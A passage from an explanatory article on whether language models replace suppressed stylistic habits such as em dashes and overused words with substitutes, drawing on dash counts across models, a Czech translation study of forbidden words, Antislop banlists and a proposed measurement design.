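|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 28 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 13 |

Counting only em dashes would miss 60 percent of DeepSeek R1's dashes and all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A search found no double hyphens from any of the 17 models, so their use in the coding logs may be specific to code.

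Neither test told the models to avoid em dashes, so the results show the models' default habits, not how they would react to a ban. However, DeepSeek R1 already uses both em dashes and en dashes, so it would likely switch to en dashes if a developer blocked only the em dash.

The writer who compared 17 models had switched from em dashes to spaced en dashes to avoid looking like a chatbot, but judged the switch "useless". The writer argues that readers who can tell the two marks apart will be looking at the content and style anyway.

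### Whether other punctuation fills the gap

An early user of GPT-5.1 thought the model had replaced em dashes with colons, but gave no counts. Arena's figures for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 allow a rough check for semicolons and full stops. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, em dashes fell by 14.4 per 1,000 words and semicolons by about 4.5, so semicolons did not replace the dashes.

Sentences also became shorter, from 12.14 words to 10.03. That means about 17 more sentences per 1,000 words, close to the combined loss of 19 dashes and semicolons, so full stops may have replaced many of them.

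The match could be partly coincidence. An aside in the middle of a sentence uses two dashes, but moving it into its own sentence adds only one full stop. People may also have asked the two models different questions, and the figures leave out commas, colons and parentheses. Even if full stops did replace the dashes, the result could be well-organised sentences or abrupt fragments, such as "There was one problem. The roof."

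### Banned words that came back in another form

The best controlled evidence of substitution concerns words in machine translation. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied models that translate English into Czech while avoiding a list of forbidden words. Czech is a hard test because most words change their endings with their role in the sentence.

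Researchers compared three methods of keeping forbidden words out of machine translations from English. One discarded any candidate translation that contained a forbidden word, and another lowered the scores of forbidden words. For the third, they trained a model to avoid the forbidden words listed after each English sentence in its input.

To measure how often forbidden words came back in another form, the researchers had the trained model translate a standard set of news articles. The model first translated each sentence without restrictions. The researchers then forbade every word that appeared in this translation but not in a human one, and the model translated the sentence again. The table shows how many forbidden words remained. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the human version, on a scale from 0 to 100.

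| What the forbidden list contained | Returned in the same form | Returned in any form | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| Word stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

With exact words on the list, a simple search would credit the model with avoiding 91 percent of them. But another 25 percent came back with different endings, so it really avoided only about 66 percent. (The software that matched different forms of a word made some errors, so these figures could be off by a few points.)

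In one sentence, eight words were forbidden. The model used four of them with different endings and a fifth with another spelling, "diskuzi" instead of "diskusi". It replaced the other three with different words, such as "skutečné" for "pravé", both of which mean "real". In another sentence, the model repeated a forbidden word unchanged after an opening quotation mark, which changed how the software divided the word into tokens.

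Jon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a model on word stems, so that one entry would cover every ending. The share of forbidden words that returned in any form rose from 34 to 39 percent, and the translations matched the human ones less well. They describe theKind of training as a partial success because it narrowed the gap between the two measures from 25 points to 17, but the gap narrowed only because more words came back unchanged.

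The BLEU scores do not show that bans improve writing. The baseline score without a ban was 30.9, but the forbidden lists came from comparisons with the human translations, so they steered the model towards those translations. In a separate paraphrasing task, the lists contained nearly all the main words of the model's first translation, right or wrong. When the trained model had to avoid all of them, its score fell from 46.5 to 13.1.

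The Antislop banlists have a similar loophole, because a ban on "flicker" does not cover "flickering". Paech and colleagues profiled 67 models and found "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" among the 120 most overused words for more than 90 percent of the models. To block all three, a banlist has to list each form separately.

Overused phrases also have close variants, so a model that can no longer write one can use another. With function words removed, "voice barely whisper" was among the top phrases for 68.7 percent of the models and "voice barely audible" for 35.8 percent.

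The gap is probably smaller in English fiction than in Czech translation, because English words have fewer endings and a storyteller can drop an idea that a translator must keep. But its size is unknown, because the published suppression rates cover only the patterns on the list.

### Searching again after a ban

To find new habits, a developer has to search again for overused patterns after the ban takes effect. The Antislop software can do this by compiling a banlist in the first round, then searching the second round's stories, which are written with the list active. Paech and colleagues explain in their settings file that further rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned".

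That comment suggests they expected new habits to appear, or had seen some, but they do not list any. Their published settings for 2,000 patterns stop the process after two rounds, which they consider enough to catch most overused patterns. The settings also prevent later rounds from adding automatically found patterns. The test results therefore measure suppression of a fixed list, so a model that replaced every listed phrase with an unlisted cliché would still have a suppression rate of 100 percent.

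The data to check this may already exist. Paech says the software saves a table of overused words and phrases for every round, so anyone who kept the files from a complete run could compare the tables from before and after the ban.

Paech and colleagues profiled one model, gemma-3-12b, again after training it with FTPO. They ranked the 200 words and phrases it now overused most and compared that ranking with those of other models and several human authors. The trained model's ranking was closer to the human authors' rankings than that of any other model they tested.

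This is some evidence that the model did not simply switch to clichés common among other models. But the comparison used only the ranking of the patterns, not how much each was overused. Any text has a top 200, even if the overuse is mild, and a new phrase used at 50 times the human rate could be on the list without changing the result much.

### What a stable vocabulary score can show

FTPO left gemma-3-12b's vocabulary almost as varied as before. One of the measures behind the diversity score is the root type-token ratio:

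$$R = \frac{V}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$V$ is the number of different words and $N$ the total number of words. Suppose a 1,000-word story has 400 different words and mentions "Elara" ten times. Its ratio is about 12.6. If the model names the character "Hemlock" instead, $V$, $N$ and the ratio stay the same. The other measures would not change either, because they depend on how often words repeat and not on which words they are.

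Replacing every em dash with a double hyphen would also leave the score unchanged, even if the software counted each punctuation mark as a word.

A stable score counts against the possibility that the model replaced thousands of banned patterns with a few new ones, because it would then probably have used fewer different words and the score would have fallen. This may be part of why DPO's score fell. FTPO uses several alternatives at each point, which should help spread the replacements out.

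### A test that would settle the question

No known study has measured what replaces em dashes when a developer suppresses them. Freeburg compared essays written with and without a ban but counted only em dashes, except in a check of the Llama essays. A fuller test would give the same model the same prompts with and without suppression. If the developer suppresses em dashes with an instruction, the test should include a third set of prompts with an unrelated style rule, because any extra instruction could change the punctuation.

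The prompts should cover essays, chat answers and code comments, since the mark used can differ between them. For every condition, the researcher would count em dashes, en dashes, spaced hyphens and double hyphens, except those in number ranges and command options. The researcher should also count commas, colons, semicolons, parentheses and full stops, and measure sentence length.

A simple measure of substitution compares the rise in one form with the fall in em dashes:

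$$S_k = \frac{r_k' - r_k}{r_d - r_d'}$$

Here $r_k$ and $r_d$ are the rates of form $k$ and of em dashes without suppression, and $r_k'$ and $r_d'$ are the rates with it. Suppose em dashes fall from 10 to 1 per 1,000 words while double hyphens rise from 0 to 3 and colons from 2 to 3.8. Double hyphens then account for 33 percent of the missing dashes and colons for 20 percent. The shares don't have to add up to 100 percent, because one full stop can replace two dashes.

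Detecting a small change in punctuation takes a lot of text. If the marks occur independently, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level would need about 55,000 words per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in colons from 3 to 4 per 1,000 words. Freeburg's 10,000 words would be enough to detect three new double hyphens per 1,000 words, but probably not the rise in colons.

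Counting punctuation marks cannot show whether a comma has replaced a dash in the same interrupted sentence or belongs to a new sentence. With an open model, a researcher could cut the text off just before each em dash, block every kind of dash at that point, and let the model finish the sentence several times. Readers who do not know the purpose of the test could then judge whether each ending still interrupts the sentence. Repeating the test with only the em dash blocked would show how often the model switches to another kind of dash.

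The last step is to search both sets of texts again for overused words and phrases. With 10,000 candidate phrases and a 5 percent significance threshold, about 500 would appear to change by chance. The researcher should therefore use half the prompts to find phrases that have become more common and the other half to confirm them.

The punctuation counts, at least, should be cheap. The comparison of 17 models' dashes cost $2.68.
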